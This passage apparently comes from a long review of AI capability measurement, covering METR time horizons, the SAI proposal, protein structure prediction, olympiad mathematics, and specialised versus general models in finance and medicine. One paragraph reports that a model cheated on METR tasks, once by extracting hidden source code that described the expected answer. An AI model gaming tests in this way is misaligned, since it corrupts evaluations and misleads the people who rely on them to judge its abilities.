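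OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, also fall more slowly with task length than the formula predicts. By October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under the formula, a task twice as long needs two such successes in a row, so the rate for tasks of four to eight hours should be 0.46 × 0.46, or about 21%. OpenAI estimated 35%. In March, when the rate for the shorter tasks was 23%, the formula would have given about 5% for the longer ones, but OpenAI estimated 13%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern even if the formula held for each task separately, but then no single error rate would describe the model.

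The formula overestimates success rates on short tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A constant error rate would imply an 80% success rate on tasks of about 93 minutes, but METR put the 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. This comparison is rough because METR reads both values off a curve fitted to the results, and it had few long tasks at the time. But it suggests that a model can complete some very long tasks and still be unreliable on quite short ones.

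LeCun's argument has some good defences. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus suggests that much of the recent improvement probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, and that succeeding half the time is not evidence of reliability. A defender could add that the tools correct errors the language model can't correct alone. That may be true, but customers buy the model and its tools together.

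An agent can also usually recover from errors in METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that very few of them are punishing. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account can't undo the mistake by running the program again, and LeCun's formula is a better guide for work like that.

Success rates are lower in everyday work, too. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside AI companies to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's chart had already put that length at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows it might be as much as ten times faster. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work.

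### Doubts about the longest horizons

Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Lee reports that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

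The shortage of hard tasks also makes the results depend more on statistical choices. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The choice of tasks matters too. When METR enlarged its collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and METR (2026) thought the new tasks probably reflected a slightly different trend.

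Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the runs in which it cheated.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. The report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is third-hand, so the exact length deserves some caution. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated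 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models did much worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

The claim that errors grow exponentially is therefore a poor reason to give up on language models, at least for long software tasks that a computer can check. Their remaining weaknesses have more to do with judgement and missing skills than with a fixed chance of error at every step.

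### Measuring the speed of learning

A model that always fails at certain tasks needs to learn them, so SAI's focus on learning speed gives it an advantage over most definitions of AGI. A laboratory that judged its models by learning speed could hardly ignore a gap such as GPT-5's lack of long-term memory. Learning speed also has no natural upper limit, unlike the Hendrycks score.

Measuring progress towards SAI by speed of learning requires a judgement about how much each task matters. If one system learns to read X-rays in a day but takes a year to learn plumbing, and another does the reverse, their speeds alone don't show which is closer to SAI. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks beyond human ability to those with "utility", which excludes an endless supply of pointless ones, but they admit that they haven't defined the term. They mention economic value and the agreement of society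 as possible definitions and leave the choice to other researchers, saying it hardly affects their argument.

The proposal to judge AI by how fast it specialises needs a way to combine speeds on different tasks into one measure of progress. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing for it would require an ever-growing list of tasks, but testing whether a system can learn any human task requires a list just as long. They could reply that a sample of unfamiliar tasks would be enough, but OpenAI could also use a sample.

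Speed also depends on what a system already knows. A model that has read every tax manual will appear to learn tax law quickly, and one that can already do the job needs no time at all. François Chollet, whose definition Goldfeder and colleagues consider closest to their own, tries to account for this by measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills relative to its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the task. Goldfeder and colleagues refer to "realistic resource constraints" but don't specify how many examples or how much computing power a system may use, so a company could improve its score just by renting more computers.

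### A narrower goal or a new name?

SAI is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Competent AGI, as Morris and colleagues define it, has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An SAI has to be able to surpass people at any task they can do, including physical ones such as plumbing, and then learn useful things that no human can do. The paper's abstract limits the human tasks to "anything important that we can do", but that brings back the problem of deciding what is important.

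In return, an SAI doesn't have to be good at everything at once. It could learn bookkeeping in March and roofing in April, even if it forgot the bookkeeping in between or produced a separate program for each job. Each program might be narrow, but a system that can learn any human job is general in the ordinary sense of the word, and it would count as AGI under any definition that accepts the ability to learn a job as well as the ability to do it. Goertzel's book similarly described AGI as systems that learn to solve new problems after their creation.

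This is a problem for the paper's use of the no free lunch theorem, which is about learning. If the theorem rules out a machine that can do everything, it also rules out one that can learn everything. Goldfeder and colleagues can avoid this problem by limiting SAI to human tasks and useful ones, which have enough in common for one system to learn them all. But most definitions of AGI are already limited to human tasks, so the same reply works for AGI.

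Eric Siegel, a former Columbia University professor who now runs an AI company, published a mostly favourable reply in Forbes, which Machine Learning Times reprinted as *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. He reads SAI as a return to narrow AI that takes on one task at a time. This reading fits the paper's advice to build the strongest available specialists and combine them where necessary, but it fits the paper's definition of SAI much less well.

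Siegel welcomes the word "adaptable" because adaptability can be measured, but he has reservations about "superhuman" and "intelligence", which keep the science-fiction appeal that made AGI so easy to hype. He adds that such a term helps attract investors, and that LeCun's new company had just raised $1 billion. The paper also recommends LeCun's long-favoured approach of building world models, which predict how a situation will change and so allow a system to plan. LeCun has a financial interest in persuading people that the field needs a new direction, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

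SAI is mostly a new name for an old and very ambitious goal, though it usefully changes what researchers would measure. The advice to specialise doesn't depend on SAI, since a company can build a protein-folding program without planning to surpass humanity at everything else. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. Getahun questions why a single system shouldn't do both if it is cheap and very good at each.

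## Protein structure and olympiad mathematics: specialists and general systems

Researchers can test Getahun's question on tasks they have scored for years, such as predicting protein structures and solving olympiad mathematics problems. Specialised systems were the first to do well at both. General-purpose models overtook them in mathematics within a year, but the specialised systems are still far ahead on proteins.

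### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Someone who knows the shape of a protein that a bacterium needs, for example, can look for a drug molecule that fits into it and stops it from working.

Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence from DNA quickly and cheaply, but determining its structure by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports about 100,000 proteins with known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. Researchers had been trying for more than 50 years to predict structure from sequence. Many hoped to do this by simulating the physics, but according to *Starting at Go*, they began to turn to statistics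 around 2010, as it became clear that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy.

Evolution provides clues about which amino acids touch in a folded protein. Suppose the 20th amino acid in a chain has a positive charge and touches the 95th, which has a negative charge, so the two attract. A mutation that makes the 20th negative would push them apart and might ruin the protein, unless a second mutation makes the 95th positive. If you line up the sequences of the same protein from thousands of species, these two positions will tend to change together, even though they are 75 places apart on the chain. Biologists call the lined-up sequences a multiple sequence alignment.

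DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 starts with a protein's amino acid sequence, searches databases for related sequences and aligns them. It can also use the known structures of similar proteins as templates. Its neural network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and revises the table and the alignment together over many rounds. Geometry limits what the table can contain, since if amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The last part of the network uses the result to place the atoms. DeepMind trained the network mainly on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have been adding to since 1971.

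### The CASP14 result and what made it possible

Since 1994, researchers have tested methods for predicting protein structures in a blind contest called CASP. As *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains, entrants predict structures that other laboratories are still determining by experiment, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. Accuracy improved slowly until 2016 and jumped in 2018 and 2020.

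The main score, GDT_TS, measures how many amino acids a prediction puts in about the right place. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one, calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about two-thirds of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. If a protein has 100 amino acids and the prediction puts 60 of them within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 90 within 4 and 98 within 8, its score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82.

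DeepMind reported a median score of 92.4 for AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, the 2020 contest. Assessors also calculated how far each group scored above the average entrant. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored two to three times as high as the runner-up on that measure, depending on the class of protein. Jumper and colleagues describe its predictions as competitive with experiment in most cases.

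In 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of AlphaFold's predictions, which grew to more than 200 million the following year. Crystallographers use such predictions as starting models when they work out a structure from X-ray data, as in *Solving protein structures by combining structure prediction, molecular replacement and direct-methods-aided model completion*. Other biologists run AlphaFold as a routine step. For example, *Two paralogous PHD finger proteins participate in natural genome editing* (2024), a study of a single-celled pond organism, used it with the default settings in Google's online notebook service. The researchers also used a GPT-3.5 chatbot to tidy up the paper's grammar.

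DeepMind had advantages that most AI projects lack. The task was well defined, with one sequence as input and one structure as output. CASP provided a clear score and a regular test whose answers were not yet public. Biologists had also spent decades and a great deal of public money collecting the structures and sequences.

The sequences greatly affect accuracy. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, tested a recent folding program called OpenDDE on 334 proteins. They measured accuracy by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is usually above 0.5 when a prediction has the right overall fold. OpenDDE scored 0.938 with alignments and 0.438 without them. Another specialist, ESMFold, scored 0.869 without an alignment, but it builds on a model trained on a vast number of protein sequences.

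DeepMind's stated aim was AGI, so both sides of the debate can cite AlphaFold. Supporters of AGI as a goal can say that it attracted the people and money for a great scientific success. Critics can say that the success came when DeepMind picked one precise problem and designed a system for it. Both are right, and the case shows that a laboratory with a grand aim need not neglect narrow work. The method didn't depend on that aim, though. In 2021, after DeepMind had outlined its approach in public, a university group led by David Baker published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Nobody knows whether such a group would have achieved this a few years later without DeepMind's work.

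### What general-purpose models know about proteins

Liu and colleagues asked four leading general-purpose models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) to write out the coordinates of a protein's amino acids without using any tools. The test covered 180 proteins of up to 300 amino acids from three collections. The models did barely better than chance. Their average TM-scores on the three collections ranged from 0.147 to 0.224, compared with 0.138 to 0.149 for a randomly wandering chain and 0.750 to 0.902 for ESMFold.

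Typing hundreds of coordinates one digit at a time is an odd way to show knowledge of a protein, and few biologists could do it. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) gave models easier tasks in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*. They chose 12 recently published proteins that had no close match among the structures published before June 2026. The models had to label each amino acid as part of a spiral, a strand or neither, and name pairs of amino acids that are far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein.

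| Model | Correct labels | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 69% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% |
| Simple guessing | 57% | 2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so general models seem to have learned a lot about proteins in less than a year. But 12 proteins are too few to rank the best models, and the models ran with different settings. Mungall and Joachimiak also didn't run AlphaFold or any other specialist system on the same proteins. Knowing that two amino acids touch is useful, but it gives far less detail than knowing the position of every atom.

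The general models did better at work like a database curator's. In one test, Mungall and Joachimiak changed a single amino acid that an enzyme needs to function and asked the models whether the enzyme would still be active. Fable 5.2 classified all 20 original enzymes of one family as active, and none of the 20 altered versions. For another enzyme, the three newer models gave a different answer from UniProt, the main public protein database, about which amino acid carries out the reaction. Mungall and Joachimiak compared the enzyme with its relatives and found strong evidence that the models were right. But the models also confidently classified two plant proteins as inactive, as UniProt does, although a published experiment had found both active.

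### Building the specialist in, or calling it

Liu and colleagues also tried to give a general model the ability to predict protein structures. Their system, Calpha, is based on Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small chat model. A specialist program first processes the protein and passes its output to Qwen. If the user wants a structure, Qwen activates a second specialist program, which places the atoms using only what it receives from Qwen.

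Calpha works, but Qwen didn't improve its accuracy. It scored 0.808, 0.635 and 0.900 on the three collections, while the two specialist programs connected directly to each other scored 0.822, 0.682 and 0.917. The difference was clearest for chains of 300 to 600 amino acids. The two set-ups were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate Qwen's effect. Training on proteins also reduced Qwen's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.4% to 70.3%. This looks like the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues warn about, though the result comes from one small model, and a much larger one might learn about proteins without losing general ability.

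A simpler solution is to let the general model run a folding program as a tool. Liu and colleagues list several research agents that do this, including the Virtual Lab, whose agents designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes Covid-19. A biologist might ask such an agent which of ten unfamiliar bacterial proteins a drug could block. The agent could run a folding program on each one, compare the results with known structures and read the relevant papers. The predicted structures would be as accurate as the specialist program can make them.

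This arrangement limits the language model, which can influence the prediction only through the inputs the folding program accepts. If a paper reports that a protein changes shape when a hormone binds to it, the agent can read the paper but can't pass the finding to a program that accepts only sequences. Liu and colleagues therefore want to build folding into a language model, but they haven't yet tested whether reasoning in words can improve a predicted structure.

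For now, the slogan that an AI for folding proteins shouldn't also fold laundry holds up well for the program that predicts the positions of a protein's atoms, but less well for the whole system a biologist uses, which can include a general model.

### Two specialists at the 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem requires a full proof and is worth 7 points. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems.

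AlphaGeometry combines a language model that suggests extra points and lines with a program that works out everything that follows from a diagram. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The language model can suggest a line from the top corner to the middle of the base, which creates two smaller triangles with matching sides. The program can then complete the proof. The first version of AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems.

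AlphaProof handled the other subjects by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It learned by searching for proofs of many practice problems and training on the proofs that passed. This training already depended partly on a general-purpose model, because most problems exist only in ordinary language and a version of Google's Gemini translated them into Lean.

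The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions under the IMO's rules. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and that the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Students get far less time, so the medal comparison is generous. DeepMind presented this narrow work, too, as progress towards AGI with advanced mathematical reasoning.

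### General models take over

A year later, general-purpose reasoning models did better, without using Lean. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Shurui Liu (2026), a mathematician at Stanford, reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score. Willison was more impressed by this than by the 2024 result because a single model had solved the problems in the allotted time and nobody had to translate them first.

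Several systems got full marks in 2026, but not all under the same conditions. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), claimed perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 students managed the same. *Premieră mondială* (2026), in the Romanian daily Jurnalul, says the IMO's organisers graded both companies' entries. In a private test by the investor Deedy Das, four more models got full marks, but AI agents based on Claude did the grading.

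| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two mathematicians, under IMO rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO, officially |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Former IMO medallists |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO, officially, according to press reports |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO, officially, according to RedNote |
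| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO, officially |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | AI agents, in a private test |

The grader matters because AI graders can give proofs too much credit. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the NVIDIA system, which beat the gold-medal threshold by one point. The system's own checking models estimated its total at about 32 points because they overrated two proofs that the official graders gave only one point each. A separate panel of AI models made the same mistake when it assessed the proofs after the contest. A perfect score from AI graders could therefore be a few points too high.

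Claude Fable 5's result is more convincing, though also unofficial. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the model completed all six problems, even in Anthropic's ordinary coding agent. Another AI model checked each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the checks. Weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs, with either of two agent programs.

The 2026 results leave open whether mathematics still needs some specialisation. NVIDIA's system combined a general model with two versions of it trained further on proofs. It made 384 attempts at each problem in the first round, then checked and revised the most promising ones. Moshkov and colleagues found that adding a differently trained version solved problems the first one couldn't, while doubling a single version's attempts helped little. In the AutoFyn tests, GLM 5.2's score rose from 20.7 points to 32.0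 when the researchers changed only the software around the model. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Huawei and RedNote haven't published enough detail to compare their models' size, computing power or number of attempts.

So part of the specialisation has moved from the model to its later training and the software that manages its attempts. This partly supports Goldfeder and colleagues, who expect a general system to succeed by specialising internally. But adapting a general model in this way takes far fewer resources than building a separate system for each branch of mathematics, and the adapted system can still work on problems stated in ordinary language.

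### FrontierMath and research problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes much harder problems, and its Tier 4 is meant to be research-level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when Tier 4 launched with 50 problems in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

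The two scores are not directly comparable, because the problem set changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems in June, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't account for most of the rise, however. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, the 2025 model would have scored below 50% even with credit for every faulty problem.

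Research also involves questions without prepared answers. Shurui Liu describes First Proof, a February 2026 experiment in which 11 mathematicians released ten lemmas (smaller results used to prove larger ones) from their current work. Experts accepted about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model and six from Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think. General models can now write proofs faster than mathematicians can check them. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified at the time. Within days it had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

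### What a proof checker still contributes

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or results it has already checked. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, one could define a number as even if it equals 2 × k for some whole number k. Given a = 2 × j and b = 2 × k, the proof must then supply a whole number that gives a + b when doubled. Lean accepts j + k after confirming that 2 × j + 2 × k = 2 × (j + k), but it rejects j + k + 1, even if the accompanying explanation is persuasive.

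Lean's kernel, the part that makes this decision, does nothing else and is small enough for people to inspect closely. It also doesn't share the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof. NVIDIA's checking models shared some of them, judging by the undeserved points they awarded. A formal checker would have caught OpenAI's sign error too, if someone had first written the proof in Lean.

Its value became clear in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the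 Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative ran several independent checkers and certified the proof a day after its release. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist James Maynard as "super excited", though he noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Someone who accidentally defines "even" so that no number qualifies can prove almost anything about even numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI released a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof had passed Lean, but critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. That question was easier to settle for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics, already contained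 a statement of it, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched.

*Magenta* (2026), a system that combines ordinary mathematical reasoning with Lean, addresses this gap with a final AI judge that compares the Lean version with the original problem and the informal argument, and rejects the solution if something important is missing. The general model interprets the informal mathematics and Lean checks the logic, so each compensates for a weakness of the other. But the judge can make mistakes too, and a person still has to check important new definitions.

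### When specialists keep their lead

General systems may have overtaken specialists in olympiad mathematics but not in protein structure prediction because they learn mostly from what people have written. Mathematicians explain their reasoning in words and symbols, and much of what helps with a proof, such as trying a simpler case or abandoning a bad idea, also helps with programming and other subjects. The information needed to predict a protein's structure is in sequence alignments and atomic coordinates, which a folding program uses directly but which seldom appear in the ordinary text that language models learn from. This explanation is inferred from only two cases, but if it is right, specialists will keep their lead on tasks that depend on unusual data and gain little from other skills, while general systems will overtake them on tasks that people already do in language and that benefit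 from practice at other tasks.

Commercial incentives could also explain part of the difference. AI companies have competed fiercely over mathematics, but they have had little reason to teach a chat model to write protein coordinates when AlphaFold is free. Calpha doesn't settle whether incentives explain the difference, because it started from a small model and got its folding ability from specialist models. A fairer test would be to train a very large general model on alignments and structures, then compare it with a specialist on proteins published afterwards. If the general model won, the specialists' current lead would seem to result from where companies had spent their money. Sutton's bitter lesson gives some reason to expect general models to win eventually.

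A specialist system can stay in use even after a general model matches its performance, because the specialist may need less computing. NVIDIA's system used about 4,800 hours of computing on advanced chips for six olympiad problems, which is acceptable for a contest but not for a routine step that a biologist repeats for thousands of proteins. A general agent also does not have to replace a good folding program if it can run that program itself.

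## Finance and medicine: specialised language models tested against general ones

Bankers and doctors work largely with words and figures, and general-purpose models are trained on a great deal of both. If specialised models keep their lead mainly on unusual data such as protein structures, it should be hard for them to stay ahead in finance and medicine. Companies have built specialised language models for both fields, so we can compare them with general ones on the same tasks and, in a few cases, on price.

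### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model it had trained from scratch for finance. Its builders thought general models could not replace specialised ones in finance. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a headline saying that a company will cut 10,000 jobs, which is bad news in ordinary language but which investors may welcome.

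BloombergGPT has 50 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Bloomberg collected 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of company filings, news and other financial text, much of it from its own archives. It added 345 billion tokens of general text so that the model would also do well at ordinary language tasks. Training took about 53 days on 512 chips.

Training on financial text helped BloombergGPT average 62.5 out of 100 on five public tests of financial language. BLOOM, the best of the three general models Bloomberg ran for comparison, averaged 54.4, although it had more than three times as many parameters and took over twice as much computing to train.

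GPT-4 came out the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests it on the same five tasks and lists the scores of much smaller models, each trained for a single task.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a news sentence is good for investors | 51 | 86 | 84 |
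| Judging the tone towards a particular subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering questions about earnings reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1, a score that drops with both false alarms and misses.

The comparison is rough. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, and their version of the headline test had six categories while Bloomberg's had nine, so the four-point gap on that test means little. GPT-4's 33-point lead on earnings reports is more convincing because it won despite a disadvantage. Those questions come in a series, and Bloomberg gave its model the correct answers to the earlier ones, while GPT-4 had to rely on its own answers. Li and colleagues suggest GPT-4 won because it is larger.

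BloombergGPT came last in four of the five rows. Specialising it was expensive, yet GPT-4 beat it on most tasks and the small single-task models beat it on all of them. But the small model that finds names scored 83 after training on similar agreements and only 17 after training on general text, so anyone who wants such a model for a new kind of document has to collect and label examples first.

None of these systems was ready to replace an analyst. On a related test, GPT-4's best score was 78%, compared with 91% for human experts. In one answer, ChatGPT got every intermediate figure right but made a billion-dollar error when adding three of them.

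### Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

In medicine, the early competition was between training models further on medical data and prompting general ones. Google made Med-PaLM 2 by training PaLM 2, a general model, on medical questions and answers. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Mahdavi, 2023) reports that it scored 86.5% on MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The original Med-PaLM, the first model to pass, had scored 67.2%.

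GPT-4, given five fixed examples and no medical training, scored 81.4%. A team at Microsoft then looked for a better way to ask the questions and called the result Medprompt (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*).

Before the test, GPT-4 answers a set of practice questions and writes out its reasoning for each. A program checks the answers against the key and discards the questions GPT-4 got wrong. When a new question arrives, say about a marathon runner with rib pain, the program finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's worked solutions. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time because it tends to pick options in certain positions. The most common of the five answers is used as the final answer.

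With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on a 1,273-question test, answering about 47 more questions correctly than Med-PaLM 2. This took five model calls per question, while Med-PaLM 2 used up to 44. GPT-4 also did better with worked solutions it had written itself than with ones written by clinicians, scoring 86.9% compared with 83.8% in a simpler set-up.

Medprompt leaves GPT-4's parameters unchanged. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes it as a way to steer a general model at run time, when the model answers. The method still needs practice questions and an answer key from medicine, but the same program works in other fields with a different set of questions. On tests in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, it raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 points, about as much as in medicine.

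This result doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, because the two systems started from different general models, though it is often cited as a victory of general over specialised AI. GPT-4 might have scored even higher with medical training like that Google gave PaLM 2. The result does show that a company's specialised model could lose its lead even if nobody built a specialised rival. Nori and colleagues also warn that exam scores don't show how useful a system would be in a clinic, where problems don't come with multiple-choice answers.

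### Two opposite verdicts on clinical assistants

By 2025 many doctors were using AI services designed for them, and researchers began to test these against general models on questions closer to practice. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two such services, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the later version in *Nature Medicine* used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better than the clinical services in all three evaluations. In one of them, the clinical services did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform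 specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The study used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which systems had written them, and said which was more accurate, more useful, better sourced, easier to check and more complete. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

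OpenEvidence came first on all five counts. On accuracy, doctors preferred it to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and the rest were ties. Averaged over all its opponents, OpenEvidence won 25 percentage points more often than it lost. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost 21 points more often than it won. Doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which may explain part of its poor result. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

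Each study took its questions from users of one side's tool. Feng and colleagues point out that the rival study drew questions from a company version of ChatGPT, and that doctors may bring different problems to ChatGPT than to OpenEvidence. The rival study also relied on 12 doctors at one institution, who scored each answer separately, while Feng and colleagues used 149 doctors from 36 states. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one of the journal's reviewers said the first version of the rival study had "fundamental flaws", but accepted that general models may well score highly on standard benchmarks.

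Feng and colleagues' study has problems too. OpenEvidence collected the data and ran the survey, although the authors don't work for the company and designed the analysis in advance. Only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it emailed finished the survey, and about half of them already used OpenEvidence. Doctors without an account also preferred it, but by a smaller margin. Its lead in accuracy was 25 points on the study's main questions but 14 on questions from HealthBench, a separate test.

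In the larger and better-designed study, OpenEvidence therefore had a real but modest advantage on the kind of question its users ask. Neither study tracked patient outcomes, and the reports don't show which service is better value for money. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer general models since both tests.

A clinical service can win a comparison without using a narrow model. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes the design of Doctorina, a system that questions patients and recommends what to do. OpenAI's o3 takes the doctor's role, GPT-5 writes the final recommendation, and smaller OpenAI models handle translation and references. Doctorina is a specialised product, but its medical ability comes largely from general-purpose models. Feng and colleagues similarly credit their own result to engineering for a particular group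 of users.

### Small models with one field or one job

The claim that narrow systems can match general ones is easier to test with small models that have been fine-tuned for a field. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished general model's parameters by continuing its training on a much smaller collection of specialised examples.

Fine-tuning for finance as a whole has mostly disappointed. *BizFinBench.v2* (2026) uses questions from real users of financial services. GPT-5 answered 61.5% correctly and the best finance model 35.7%, which was 5.6 points below a general model of the same size. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which asked models to find errors in financial documents, suggests that one reason may be that fine-tuning improves a model less than moving to a newer general one. Training Qwen2.5-7B for finance raised its score from 9.9 to 15.8, but Qwen3-8B, a newer general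 model of about the same size, scored 40.0 with no financial training.

Medical models have the same problem. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on clinical text, attributes their weak results partly to outdated base models and to training data taken from research papers rather than patients' records. Developers can narrow the gap by rebuilding specialised models on each new general model, but that adds to the cost.

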